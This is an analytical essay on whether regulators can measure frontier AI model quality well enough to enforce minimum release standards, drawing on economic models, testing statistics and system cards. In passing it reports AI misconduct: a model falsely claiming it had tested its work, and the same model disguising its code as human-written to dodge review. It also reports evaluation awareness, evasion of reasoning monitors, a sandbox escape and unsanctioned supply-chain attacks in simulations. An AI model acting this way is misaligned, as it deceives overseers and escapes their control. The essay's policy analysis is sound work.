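# Can regulators observe the quality of frontier AI models well enough to enforce minimum standards?

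## What would a regulator have to know to enforce a minimum quality standard?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable of its time. General-purpose means that one model can write software, answer medical questions and carry out tasks on a computer. The models behind Claude and ChatGPT are examples. The developer is the company that trains the model and decides when to release it. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) instead defined frontier models by their danger, as highly capable, general-purpose models that could pose severe risks to public safety. They conceded that their wording was not precise enough for a regulator to use. Defining frontier models by rank is also difficult, because the set of qualifying models changes as new ones are released.

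Developers test a model before they release it (pre-deployment testing), sometimes with outsiders' help, and then largely decide for themselves whether to release it. A minimum quality standard would forbid release until the model's quality reached a stated level. Quality here means how well the model meets the requirements that matter for release, chiefly safety and reliability.

To enforce a minimum quality standard, someone outside the company has to judge, before anything has gone wrong, whether a particular model is good enough. Governments also have other tools. A waiting period holds every model back for a fixed time regardless of its quality, so the regulator only has to check dates. A disclosure rule makes the developer publish what it knows but doesn't restrict release; Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, puts California's SB 53 in this class. A tax charges the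 developer for the harm it is likely to cause, though Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, argue that taxes fall short, partly because the regulator cannot observe what developers expect to go wrong. Liability makes the developer pay after the harm, when a court can examine the injury. Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, studies how liability combines with rules on who gets access and when.

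A regulator would also have to define "release". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview records that the company opened an early version to its own staff on 24 February 2026, gave the model to a limited set of partner organisations in April, and did not offer it to the public. (A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a model.) The February step was internal deployment, which is a developer's own use of a model it has not released. A standard triggered by general availability would have applied to neither step.

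### Four things that "quality" can mean

In Qi's economic model, quality is a single number that rises with development time. Harm falls as quality rises, and a perfect AI model causes no harm. This simplification is reasonable for a proof about timing, but for a real AI model the number would have to represent at least four properties, which do not rise and fall together.

Capability, the simplest of these, is which tasks a model can perform and how well. Reliability is whether it performs them every time, still performs them when conditions change slightly, and avoids disaster when it fails. The usual score is an average, so it can hide the difference. Suppose two AI agents each succeed in half of their attempts. One always completes the same half of its tasks and always fails the rest, while the other has a 50% chance of success on every task. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) distinguish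 them in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* by running each task several times, taking the share *p* of runs that succeed, computing (2*p* − 1)², and averaging over the tasks. The first agent scores 1 and the second scores 0. A business can use the first agent once it learns which tasks not to give it.

Rabanser and colleagues applied this and eleven other measures to 15 models on two benchmarks, which are standardised sets of test tasks. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose but reliability barely improved. Their measures cover consistency, robustness to small changes such as a rephrased request, predictability (whether the model's stated confidence matches its results) and the severity of failures. They left severity out of the overall average because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would otherwise score fairly well.

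Resistance to misuse, or how hard it is for somebody with bad intentions to get harmful help, is a separate quality. Much of it can depend on safeguards outside the model itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes one model released in two configurations in June 2026. Both have the same weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, but Fable, the public version, also has classifiers, which are filters that detect requests in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. In Anthropic's own apps, a request that triggers a classifier goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, far behind Mythos. The current pair works the same way, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives these safeguards as the reason the company can offer Fable to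 everyone.

The last property is the model's own tendency to misbehave, even when no user means harm. Researchers call the opposite tendency alignment, which the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as a model's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Anthropic's list of shortcomings for Mythos 5 includes two cases that better filters against criminals would not have prevented. In one, the model said it had tested its work from end to end when it had not. In the other, it tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review.

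Mythos Preview shows how widely these properties can diverge, since it was less safe to release than earlier, less capable models without being worse behaved. Anthropic found it to be the best-aligned model it had trained, by essentially every available measure. But Anthropic also rated the overall risk from misalignment as very low but higher than for previous models, and it withheld the model from the public largely because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, explains that more capable models can do more harm if they fail, and quotes Anthropic's comparison with mountain guides. A careful, seasoned guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because people follow the seasoned guide onto harder ground.

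Mythos Preview's successor, Mythos 5, was more capable, slightly less aligned, and better than any earlier model on one outside test of resistance to hijacking by hidden instructions. No single ranking fits those results. A weighted average would not help much either, because strong coding skill could offset weak resistance to misuse. A regulator would do better to set a separate minimum for each property that protects people. A safety standard has little reason to set a minimum for capability, since nobody needs protecting from a model that is merely bad at programming, but capability still matters because it determines how high the other minimums have to be.

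### What the regulator can find out, and what it can prove

Suppose a homeowner pays a painter to put two coats on her bedroom walls and goes to work. The walls look fine that evening, but only the painter knows whether he applied one coat or two, so the number of coats is private information. If she stays at home and watches him stop after one coat, the quality of the job is observable to her. It is still not verifiable, because she could not prove to a court what she saw. It becomes verifiable if she can show dated photographs, or if a surveyor can take a chip from the wall and count the layers.

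The painter might also lock the bedroom door, leaving the customer unable to check work she could easily judge if she had the right to go in. Or there might be damp in the plaster that neither of them knows about.

All of this applies to AI. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests, and that they don't disclose much of this. A legal right of entry would give a regulator access to this information, though the extent of access can vary. An outside evaluator is a person or body, public or private, that assesses a model and does not belong to its developer. Outside evaluators work at different access levels, from public documents at the lowest to internal systems and staff at the highest.

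Access does not guarantee understanding, however. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so an outsider who doubts a developer's account of it can hardly repeat the training to check. Developers also lack some of the knowledge a regulator would need. According to Bengio and colleagues, they cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge in a new model, and nobody can yet give robust, quantified assurance that a model will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. Anthropic discovered some of the problems in its safety processes only after its staff had begun using Mythos Preview, so an inspector with full access to its records would not have found them there any earlier.

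A regulator may also observe a fault but not be able to prove it to a judge. Language models give varying answers to the same request. If a government tester gets dangerous instructions from a model, the developer may reply days later that it cannot reproduce the result, or that it has since changed the filters.

### What an enforceable standard needs

For a refusal to hold up, a regulator needs a defined threshold, a measurement that tracks the quality the threshold covers, assurance that the model it tested is the one released, and evidence strong enough to justify refusing.

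"Reasonably safe" is not a defined threshold. Qi notes the repeated delays in writing technical standards for the European Union's AI Act, and warns that a standard nobody can define precisely may serve only as a delay. Even when a threshold is clearly defined, the people who wrote it can struggle to tell whether a model close to it has crossed it. One threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is whether a model could compress two years of AI progress into one, which is fairly definite on paper. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview fell short of it, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. Two months later, it placed Mythos 5 below its threshold for help with novel biological and chemical weapons, and called this a much less clear judgment than before.

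A regulator has to measure the property itself, not something that usually accompanies it. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer. The warm models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed about the same, so a regulator using a threshold on those scores would have passed them.

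Tests for dangerous capabilities raise a further problem, because a low score is reassuring only if the testers got the model to show the most it can do, which specialists call elicitation. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and act differently as a result. Anthropic reported significant rates of this recognition, called evaluation awareness, in Mythos 5, and it was not always visible in what the model wrote.

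A regulator would also have to know exactly what it had tested. Fable and Mythos have identical weights but get very different results on cybersecurity tasks, so a certificate for "the model" would be ambiguous. Smaller changes matter too. Anthropic found that its June model had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt in its claude.ai app, the standing instructions that precede every conversation there. A regulator who tested the model without those instructions would have seen the regression, while one who tested the app might have seen very little of it. Both results would have been accurate, but a business that builds its own product on the model does not automatically get the app's instructions.

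Gaps in the evidence count against release if the developer must show that its model meets the standard, but in favour of release if the regulator must show that it falls short. Civil aviation can place a demanding burden of proof on manufacturers because its engineers have ways to reason about very small risks; Rabanser and colleagues cite the US target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Nobody can make a comparable calculation for a frontier model. Requiring proof of safety to that level might therefore block every model, while requiring equally firm proof of danger might block none. A workable standard has to require something between these extremes and specify what evidence would meet it.

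### How well is well enough?

A regulator can wrongly approve a model that is below the standard (a false pass) or wrongly refuse one that meets it (a false fail). With a given test, raising the pass mark reduces false passes but increases false fails, and lowering it does the reverse. Reducing both requires a better test. How good the test has to be depends on how much harm each mistake does.

Let *p* be the probability, given the evidence, that the model is below the standard. Let *A* be the loss from a false pass (approving a substandard model) and *B* the loss from a false fail (refusing a model that meets the standard). Approving the model has an expected loss of *p* × *A*, and refusing it has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *B*. Refusing therefore has the lower expected loss when *p* is greater than *B* / (*A* + *B*). If the two losses are equal, the regulator should refuse the model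 once it is more likely than not to be substandard. If the loss from a false pass is 99 times as large, the regulator should refuse once *p* exceeds 1%.

Suppose one in ten of the models that developers submit is substandard, and a test catches nine in ten of those but wrongly fails one in ten good models. These figures are invented but not absurd. The chance that a model is substandard then falls from 10% before the test to about 1.2% if it passes, and rises to 50% if it fails.

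If a false pass does nine times as much harm as a false fail, the regulator should refuse any model with more than a 10% chance of being substandard. This test is good enough to apply that limit, because models that pass are below it and models that fail are above it. If a false pass does 99 times as much harm, the limit is 1%, and even a model that passes is slightly above it. The regulator would have to refuse every model regardless of the result, so the test would be useless. Whether a test is good enough therefore depends on the harm the regulator is trying to prevent. In this sense, a regulator can observe quality well enough when the test result can justify changing its decision.

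Real losses are much harder to state than these. A model that sometimes gets a customer's refund wrong does limited damage, and the company that uses it can correct the mistake. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon could lead to a great many deaths. The harm also depends on how the model is released. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can repair or withdraw it. Once the developer has published the weights, others can copy and alter them and the developer can't stop them, so a false pass for the same model does more harm.

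False fails also harm people, though those people are harder to identify. The skill that made Mythos Preview dangerous in attackers' hands also helps defenders find and repair flaws in their software, and withholding the model from everyone would have left some of those flaws open. Anthropic released it only to organisations that maintain important software, which in effect reduced the harm of refusing a full release. A regulator with that option can refuse full release on weaker evidence than one that has to choose between full release and none.

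## Why does the case for quality standards depend on seeing quality?

The economic case for a minimum quality standard is that developers gain by beating competitors to release, so they release AI models that are not yet good enough, and a standard stops them. Qi turned this argument into a mathematical model in a preliminary paper of March 2026, and ranked a well-chosen standard above a tax and far above a waiting period. That ranking depends on Qi's assumption that everyone already knows how good each AI model is.

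### A race between two developers

Two developers begin work at the same moment, and each decides only when to release. As noted earlier, quality *q* rises with development time *t*, and the harm to society, *h*(*q*), falls as quality rises. Progress is quick at first and then slows down. Customers pay more for a better model. Whoever releases first gets a share α of the market, which is more than half, and the other developer gets the rest. If they release together, they get half each. Both prefer money now to money later, at a discount rate *r*. With *v*(*q*) for what customers will pay, a developer earns

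profit = e^(−*rt*) × *v*(*q*(*t*)) × market share.

Harm does not appear in this formula, because other people bear it.

In Qi's worked example, *q*(*t*) = 1 − e^(−γ*t*), *v*(*q*) = *q* and *h*(*q*) = (1 − *q*)². The speed of development γ is 1, the discount rate is 0.1, and the first developer takes 70% of the market. The units of time are arbitrary.

A developer with no rival would release at *t* = ln 11, or 2.40, when quality is 0.91 and further improvement no longer makes up for the delay. If two rivals both plan to release then, either can release slightly earlier with practically the same model and take 70% of the market instead of 50%. The other can anticipate this and release even earlier.

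Developers stop undercutting each other when releasing first earns no more than releasing second. The second developer has no rival left to beat, so it waits until time 2.40 and earns 0.3 × e^(−0.24) × 0.91, or about 0.215. A developer that releases first at time *t* earns 0.7 × e^(−0.1*t*) × (1 − e^(−*t*)), which reaches 0.215 at *t* = 0.38, when quality is only 0.32.

A bigger prize for being first makes the race worse by bringing releases forward. Lowering the first-mover share to 60% in the same equations delays the release from 0.38 to 0.72. Adding a third developer to the original case, so that the two followers split the remaining 30%, brings the release forward to about 0.17. Qi concludes that more competition makes releases less safe, which puts safety policy at odds with antitrust policy.

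Some recent events fit the story. Qi points out that xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released new models within two weeks in November 2025, and that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause when safety lagged behind. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that holding back alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals continued. Kaplan's remark is better evidence than the cluster of releases, which could have more ordinary causes, such as new chips reaching every developer at about the same time.

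### What each rule does to the race

Qi measures welfare by adding up the value of the two releases, subtracting the harm and discounting for time. When both developers release at *t*, and harm has a weight λ of 1, welfare is 2e^(−0.1*t*) × [*q*/2 − (1 − *q*)²]. The release time that maximizes welfare, *t*\*\*, is ln 14, or about 2.64. Quality is then 13/14, or about 0.93.

| Rule | Release time | Quality at release | Welfare |
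|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 0.32 | −0.587 |
| Waiting period of 0.19 with the model frozen | 0.38 | 0.17 | −1.144 |
| Tax equal to the harm | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.109 |
| Voluntary commitments that hold | 2.40 | 0.91 | 0.702 |
| Standard set at *q*(*t*\*\*) | 2.64 | 0.93 | 0.705 |

The standard works because it stops a developer from getting ahead of its rival by releasing slightly sooner. Neither can release before 2.64, and neither wants to wait longer, since even a developer with no rival would have released at 2.40. So both release at 2.64. The regulator doesn't have to set the standard very precisely, because by the same formula any level between 0.90 and 0.95 gives welfare within 1% of the best.

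The tax makes a poor model expensive to release, which delays release to 0.78 and recovers 54% of the lost welfare. But the first developer still takes 70% of the market, so developers keep racing. The race causes nearly all of the loss in this example. A single developer that cared nothing about harm would release at 2.40 and produce welfare of 0.702, which is 0.003 below the best. Voluntary commitments reach the same result if each developer can detect and punish the other's broken promises. If they can't, Qi expects both to ignore the promises.

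One step in the derivation is doubtful. Qi has both developers release at 0.38, where they split the market and earn 0.15 each, although either could earn 0.215 by waiting until 2.40. It seems more likely that one releases a poor model early and the other releases a good one much later. Welfare would then be about 0.06 without any rule, instead of −0.587, and would rise to about 0.41 under the tax. It would stay at 0.705 under the standard, still the highest of the three.

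The result for waiting periods is more doubtful. Under Qi's version of the rule, a developer declares its model finished, a review period begins, and the developer may not change the model until release. Drug companies face a similar rule, since they can't reformulate a drug while the regulator reviews it. Qi argues that developers will rush to declare. To release at 0.38 after a wait of 0.19, a developer has to declare at 0.19, when quality is 0.17. If the wait is longer than 0.38, developers declare at once and eventually release a model they have barely developed.

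That conclusion does not follow from the payoffs in Qi's appendix. The wait delays everyone's income equally, whether they lead or follow, so it cancels out when a developer compares the two. Developers would declare at 0.38, when they would otherwise have released. Quality would stay at 0.32, and the same poor model would come out a little later.

Quality falls only if something else fixes the release date. A rival in another country might do this. If a foreign developer with no waiting period will release at time 0.38, a developer that must wait 0.19 between freezing its model and releasing it can match that date only by freezing the model at 0.19. Qi also lists conditions for a delay to backfire: the model is frozen, competition is intense, and the benefits of being first come at the declaration instead of the release.

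Without the freeze, Qi expects a waiting period to help, because the developer keeps improving the model during the wait. In the example, release would move to about 0.58, quality would rise to 0.44 and welfare to about −0.18. This assumes that developers don't declare sooner, though they would lose nothing by doing so if they could keep working. Even if they did, a wait longer than 0.38 would constrain them, because it would guarantee a minimum development time. Qi adds that a review could also be worthwhile if it screened out bad models. That would require someone to use the waiting period to find out which models are bad.

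### A regulator that never has to measure anything

In Qi's basic model, quality depends only on development time, and everyone knows the formula. A minimum quality standard of 0.93 is therefore equivalent to a ban on release before time 2.64, which the regulator could enforce by checking only the release date.

This stops working when developers work at different speeds. At time 2.64, a developer that works half as fast has reached a quality of 0.73, while one that works twice as fast passed 0.93 at time 1.32. To work out when a developer will reach a given quality, the regulator would have to know the developer's speed and when development began. That starting date is hard to identify when a developer builds each model on work it did for the last one.

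Qi analyses developers with different speeds and sketches a version in which progress is partly random. In the random version, a standard has an extra advantage over a waiting period, because a developer that suffers a setback can keep working until *q* first reaches the threshold. Elapsed time doesn't show when that happens, so someone has to observe *q* directly, which Qi assumes is possible.

The regulator also needs to observe quality to set the tax. A model of quality 0.85 does harm of (1 − 0.85)², or 0.0225, and the tax should equal that harm. If the regulator believes that the model's quality is 0.93, it charges about 0.005, less than a quarter of the correct amount. The waiting period and the voluntary commitments not to release before a certain date require no knowledge of quality.

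Qi leaves private information about capabilities to later work, which is a common simplification. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), which studies how AI providers and the businesses that use their models pay for safety, likewise assumes perfect enforcement and a workable audit backed by large enough fines. Buhai's *Real Option AI* (2025) is closer to a regulator's real position. In its model, the developer privately observes the state of its technology, while the public gets only noisy signals about performance and safety, and the developer controls how often they are released.

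Even the finding that developers release too early depends on what they know. In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), neither of two developers knows whether its technology is safe. Each can release in the first period, which reveals whether the technology is safe, or run beta tests, which give an imperfect indication, and then decide in the second period whether to release. Because the two technologies are similar, each developer also learns something about the safety of its own from its rival's release.

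When tests are accurate and the first developer gains a large advantage, the familiar race can follow. When tests are poor, fewer developers may release models than would maximise their joint profits, because each hopes to learn from the other's release without taking the risk. Choi and colleagues still see a case for regulation based on risk assessment, because the race may persist even when liability rules are well designed. However, they assume that a developer can end the harm by withdrawing an unsafe model, which is not true once its weights are public.

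### Adding a test that makes mistakes

The following calculation is not in Qi's paper. It keeps Qi's standard of 13/14 (about 0.9286) but assumes the regulator doesn't know *q* and instead has a test whose score equals true quality plus a random error. The errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and their typical size is the standard error. Scores can therefore exceed 1 even though quality can't.

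A model with a true quality of 0.85 does more than four times as much harm as a model at the standard (0.0225 against 0.0051), so the regulator would like to refuse it. If the regulator measures quality with a standard error of 0.05, the model is 0.0786, or 1.57 standard errors, below the pass mark. A normally distributed error would raise its measured quality enough to give it a false pass about 5.8% of the time.

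Suppose the developer can try ten times and keep the best result. If the errors are independent across attempts, the chance of failing all ten is 0.942 to the tenth power, or 0.55, so the model passes 45% of the time. If the standard error is 0.2, the gap shrinks to 0.39 standard errors, and the model passes 35% of the time on a single attempt and almost always within ten.

The regulator could raise the pass mark. JCGM (2012), an international guide to judging whether a measured item meets its specification, calls the margin between the required value and the pass mark a guard band. It calls the probability of a false pass the consumer's risk and the probability of a false fail the producer's risk. To limit the consumer's risk to 5% for a model just under the standard, the regulator has to raise the pass mark by 1.645 standard errors. With a standard error of 0.05, the pass mark rises from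 0.929 to 1.011.

The passing score of 1.011 is higher than the maximum quality, *q* = 1. Even a perfect model passes only if the error adds at least 0.011 to its score, so it fails 59% of the time. More development would not improve its chances.

| | Standard error 0.05 | Standard error 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model of quality 0.85 passes at one attempt | 6% | 35% |
| It passes if the best of ten attempts counts | 45% | 99% |
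| It passes if the average of ten attempts counts | almost never | 11% |
| Pass mark that holds false passes at 5% | 1.011 | 1.258 |
| Perfect model fails at that pass mark | 59% | 90% |

Taking the best of ten attempts gives a very different result from averaging them, even though the regulator runs the same tests in both cases. If it averages, the regulator needs a standard error of about 0.022 to pass a perfect model 95% of the time and fail one just under the standard 95% of the time. Reaching that from a standard error of 0.05 takes about five times as much testing, and reaching it from 0.2 takes 85 times as much. These figures hold only if the errors are independent, because repeating a test that has the same blind spot every time doesn't remove the blind spot.

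The errors in this example are invented, and a real standard might leave more room above the threshold. A real standard would also be harder to test against. JCGM's procedures apply to an item with a single measurable property that has an essentially unique true value, such as the length of a steel gauge block. A frontier model has at least the four kinds of quality described earlier, and nobody knows how large the measurement error is for some of them.

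Rules on retakes also affect how hard people prepare. Ling, Sen and Ziani (2026), in *Effort Matters in Score-Based Admissions*, compared two ways of scoring American university applicants who sit an entrance test twice. Some universities count the better complete sitting, while others combine the best mathematics score and the best verbal score from either sitting. Both methods raise the expected score above that of a single attempt, and combining scores raises it more. In the paper's model, combining scores also leads students to prepare less for the first sitting, because they can keep a lucky result in one subject and then work on the other. A regulator with separate minimums for reliability and resistance to misuse would encourage the same behaviour if a developer could pass one in March and the other in April, with different versions of its model.

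Making attempts expensive is a partial remedy. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) studies a company that privately knows how well its product works and decides whether to pay for a trial, as drug companies do. The company goes ahead only if the chance of approval times the revenue from approval covers the cost of the trial. A model with a 6% chance of passing is not worth submitting if an attempt costs more than 6% of what a pass would bring in. Stricter tests keep more weak products away, but they also discourage some good ones.

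A pass for a frontier model may be worth so much that no ordinary testing fee would deter a developer from submitting a weak model. The fee also deters only developers that know their model is weak. Hossain and colleagues also found that a company with a substandard product does best to run the smallest trial allowed, since a larger one would cost more and be more likely to expose the product. That is a good reason for the regulator, not the developer, to decide how much testing is enough.

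### When developers work on the score

So far the developer has improved its model and accepted whatever score the test gave. It could also try to raise the score directly, for instance by training the model on questions like those in the test, or by fixing the exact failures the test checks for and leaving similar ones unfixed.

Qi's quality curve shows when a developer would be tempted to prepare for the test instead of improving its model. Raising a model from 0.85 to the standard takes 0.74 units of time, more than a quarter of the whole development period, while the same improvement at the very beginning takes 0.08. Progress is slowest near the top, so the temptation is strongest there. A developer that can gain the missing points in less than 0.74 units by preparing for the test saves time, which is very valuable in a race.

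A more precise test doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the developer adds 0.10 to the score of its 0.85 model without making the model any better. The model wrongly passes 67% of the time when the standard error is 0.05, and 98% of the time when it is 0.01, because the more precise test measures the inflated score more accurately.

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, prove a related result for social media platforms. An auditor scores each item for how harmful it looks and approves the platform if the items it recommends average no more than 0.20. But a platform can often present the same harmful post with a different caption or wording. If one version scores 0.10, the platform can recommend only that version and still pass, so passing the audit guarantees nothing about how harmful the recommended posts are.

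The proposed remedy is to group equivalent versions together and give every version the highest score in its group. In the paper's example, every harmful item then scores at least 0.85, so a platform that passes can make at most 0.20/0.85, or 23.5%, of its recommendations harmful. But the auditor has to decide in advance which versions are equivalent, and bad decisions weaken the guarantee. Deciding this seems much harder for a frontier model, because a user can phrase the same dangerous request in countless ways and spread it over several conversations.

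A standard can also reward the developer for something that is visible but isn't safety. In Burnat and Davidson's *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), a vendor decides how open its AI system will be to audits and, separately, how much to reduce the harm the system causes. Customers require a minimum level of openness. The vendor meets that minimum exactly, because greater openness costs money and makes the vendor easier to catch. It reduces harm only as far as the risk of penalties makes worthwhile.

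In the worked example, the chance of harm is 60% if the vendor does nothing, and the best level for society is zero. When customers find it very hard to switch vendors and there are no independent audits, the chance falls only to 37%. Easier switching reduces it to 27%, because customers who can leave have more reason to monitor the vendor. Adding strong independent audits brings it to zero. All the numbers are illustrative, and the zero depends on giving the auditors a lot of power. But the vendor meets the visible requirement in all three cases, so a regulator who checked only that requirement could not tell them apart.

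Regulators could respond to inflated scores by raising the pass mark. *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025) cites a result by Perez-Richet and Skreta that when the tested party can falsify its results with effort, the best test has a pass mark above the true threshold, so even qualified applicants have to falsify to pass. For AI models, this would mean that honest developers also spent part of their time on the score. The increase would come on top of the guard band, which already failed most perfect models.

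### A floor under the wrong company

Even a regulator that measures safety perfectly can make things worse. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes a general-purpose developer that builds a model to some level of safety and a specialist company that adapts it for a particular use and can make it safer. Customers pay for the safety of the finished product, and the two companies share the revenue. Each company's cost grows with the square of the safety it adds.

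In the simplest example, the finished product reaches a safety level of 0.5 without regulation. If the developer and the specialist split the revenue equally, each contributes 0.25. Now the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, which is slightly below its current level. The developer stops investing in safety because it knows the specialist must meet the standard anyway. The specialist then makes the entire safety contribution, barely breaks even, and stops at the legal minimum, so safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

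The loss can be larger. With the same equal split, the paper's formulas imply that any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, and a floor just above 0.375 lowers it by a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both companies get a share of the revenue, some weak floor lowers safety.

Minimum standards for both companies can do much better. If the developer has to reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and both companies earn more than they did without regulation. Each had wanted the other to invest more but couldn't hold it to a promise. But a test of the finished product doesn't show how much the developer contributed, so the regulator also has to measure the model before the specialist adapts it.

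### Does harm fall as quality rises?

Qi uses one number, *q*, to determine both what customers will pay and how much harm the model does. If *q* means capability, customers would plausibly pay more for a model with a higher *q*, but that model may not do less harm. If *q* means safety, a higher *q* means less harm almost by definition, but it is no longer obvious that *q* rises with every month of development or that customers will pay for it.

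OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra illustrates the difficulty. OpenAI found that it was less likely overall to violate security and safety restrictions than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also found that Astra could evade the systems that monitor its written reasoning, mainly in tests that instructed it to. And OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the company's critical threshold for cybersecurity, after the model escaped a web browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer.

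Outside testers' results are also mixed. The security company Irregular tested both models on offensive tasks. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that average success in finding and exploiting software flaws rose from 85% to 100%, while success in avoiding detection hardly changed, at 51% and 52%. Irregular judged that attackers with access to Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, though not to fully hardened ones. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in September 2026 that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such attacks tamper with software that others rely on.

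AISI's finding and OpenAI's can both be right, because a model may break fewer rules on average and still break one particular rule more often. But a regulator using Qi's formula would not know whether to give Astra a higher or lower *q* than its predecessor.

A more realistic formula for expected harm would multiply the chance of a failure by the damage a failure can do. If a new model fails half as often as the old one, but each failure does three times as much damage, expected harm rises by 50%. The new model would still pass a fixed limit on the failure rate more easily than the old one, so the regulator also has to measure capability and set a stricter limit for more capable models.

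This also weakens the result that a single developer, indifferent to harm, would release at nearly the right time. In Qi's example, the developer does so because the improvements that customers pay for also make the model safe. When customers pay for a skill that attackers can also use, each month of work can make the developer richer and its model more dangerous to the public, even without a rival.

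Development time also does not produce safety by itself. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a working paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn in which developers divide their resources between moving faster and making their systems safer. Two developers could spend the same amount of time on their models and end up with very different levels of safety. AISI's tests of safeguards against misuse are consistent with this, since the safeguards' effectiveness varied hugely with the developer, the type of harmful request and whether the weights were public. A regulator that knew only how capable a model was and how long its developer had worked on it would know little about how well its safeguards worked.

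## How much can testing before release show?

Somebody has to try a model's safeguards to find out how well they work. Tests before release can expose a model that misbehaves often, but they are much weaker evidence that a model will almost never do something terrible, or that it lacks an ability nobody has yet seen it use.

### How a test turns behaviour into a number

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes current practice in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) as structured tests of a model in a given area, followed by an analysis of the results. METR, a nonprofit that studies AI agents, details one such test in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, which is usually several times longer than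 the model takes.

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a result that a program can check. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of these tasks and times the successful attempts.

A language model on its own only produces text, so METR connects it to a scaffold, which is software that lets the model use tools and see the results. For elicitation, staff try the model on a small group of practice tasks, choose the scaffold that suits it and fix failures that have nothing to do with its ability. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger, separate set.

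Automatic checks grade the roughly 1,000 runs. Software and staff flag runs in which the model may have cheated, and several reviewers decide whether to change the scores. METR then fits a curve to the results and reads off the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%. The process typically takes at least one or two weeks.

METR reports only a number, but a minimum quality standard also needs a threshold, the score at which the decision changes. Developers already use a kind of threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that twelve companies have published safety policies and that every policy in its original 2024 comparison used capability thresholds.

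Choices at any of these steps can change the result. In March, METR (2026) reported correcting a mistake in how it fitted the curve. The correction lowered its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20%.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a tester runs *n* trials and the model never fails. Let *f* be the model's true chance of failing in any one trial, and assume that the trials are independent. The chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *f*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *f* is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

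(1 − *f*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *f*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *f* is small, ln(1 − *f*) is very close to −*f*, so

*f* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a model completes 300 trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is at most 1%, because a model that failed more often would have less than a 5% chance of producing that result. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million with the same confidence takes about three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the upper bound rises to about 4.7 divided by the number of trials, so testers need about 4.7 million trials in total, with no second failure.

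The table shows what these bounds would mean for a hypothetical model that people used a billion times a day.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, but the trials alone can't show that. A thousand failures a day might be tolerable if each one is a wrong answer about a train time, but not if each one gives somebody working instructions for a biological weapon.

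At METR's pace of about 1,000 runs in a week or two, three million runs would take more than half a century. Short conversations are much quicker to test than day-long software projects, and volunteers can help. Gray Swan, a security company, runs public contests in which people try to make models break their rules. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* counts 5.7 million attempts by 4,508 people against 26 models, an average of about 219,000 per model. Even if a model never failed in that many attempts, the result would only rule out failure rates above roughly 1 in 73,000.

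In all, 157,308 attempts succeeded, or 2.8%, so the record was far from clean. In the November contest, the break rate per attempt was between 0.3% for the hardest model to break and 11.4% for the easiest. A regulator can measure failures this common with a few thousand trials. The 3/*n* limit matters most for rare catastrophes, and for common failures once developers have made them rare.

The same arithmetic explains why METR doesn't report a 99% time horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, and broken tasks would distort the result. If 2% of the tasks are impossible because of an error in the test, even a perfect model can't score 99%.

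### Real use is not a random draw from the test

The formula treats the trials as a random sample of everything people will ask the model to do, but no such sample exists before release. A developer can replay requests that people made to an earlier model, but a more capable model attracts new uses, and testers have to guess what those uses will be.

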